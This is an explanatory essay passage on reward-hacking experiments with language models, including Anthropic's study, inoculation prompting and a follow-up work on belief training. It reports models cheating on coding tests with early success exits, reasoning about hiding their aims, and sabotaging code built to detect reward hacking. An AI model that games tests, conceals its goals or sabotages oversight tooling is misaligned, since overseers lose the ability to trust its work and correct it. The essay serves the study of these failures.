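Experiments on language models can test what a bad reward teaches. A coding model is rewarded for passing tests, and it can sometimes pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training that the researchers knew it could exploit. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before the tests could fail.

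When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Safety training based on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when carrying out longer tasks on its own.

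The researchers then added a line to the model's instructions during training, telling it that reward hacking was acceptable. With this method, called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern in new experiments. Misalignment rose when models began to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about as well as models that had never cheated.

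*Shallow Beliefs* also tested changing the model's beliefs instead of its instructions, by training it on invented documents implying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even under hostile questioning and in debate, and described its own cheating more favourably. However, the training did not protect it from the wider misalignment.

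These results support part of the argument from evolution, since rewarding one kind of behaviour produced others that nobody had rewarded. But the evolutionary models do not explain why the inoculation prompt works. In those models, payoffs and information determine which tastes spread. With the inoculation prompt, the reward and the cheating stayed almost the same, but the wider behaviour depended on how the instructions described the cheating. Unlike natural selection, this training starts with a model that has already learned from human text. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from this text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding cheating also strengthens the other conduct.

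The experiments are weaker evidence about goals. They measure what models do and write, which can show the objective their behaviour appears to serve but does not identify a scale that the models use to choose between plans. A model that behaves well in conversation and badly in longer tasks may have a hidden goal, or it may have learned different habits for different settings. Blocking the model's usual way of misbehaving would help tell these apart, because a model with a goal should look for another way to reach it. The Anthropic figures also come from tasks that researchers chose because the model could exploit them, after telling it how, so they do not show how often ordinary training has this effect.
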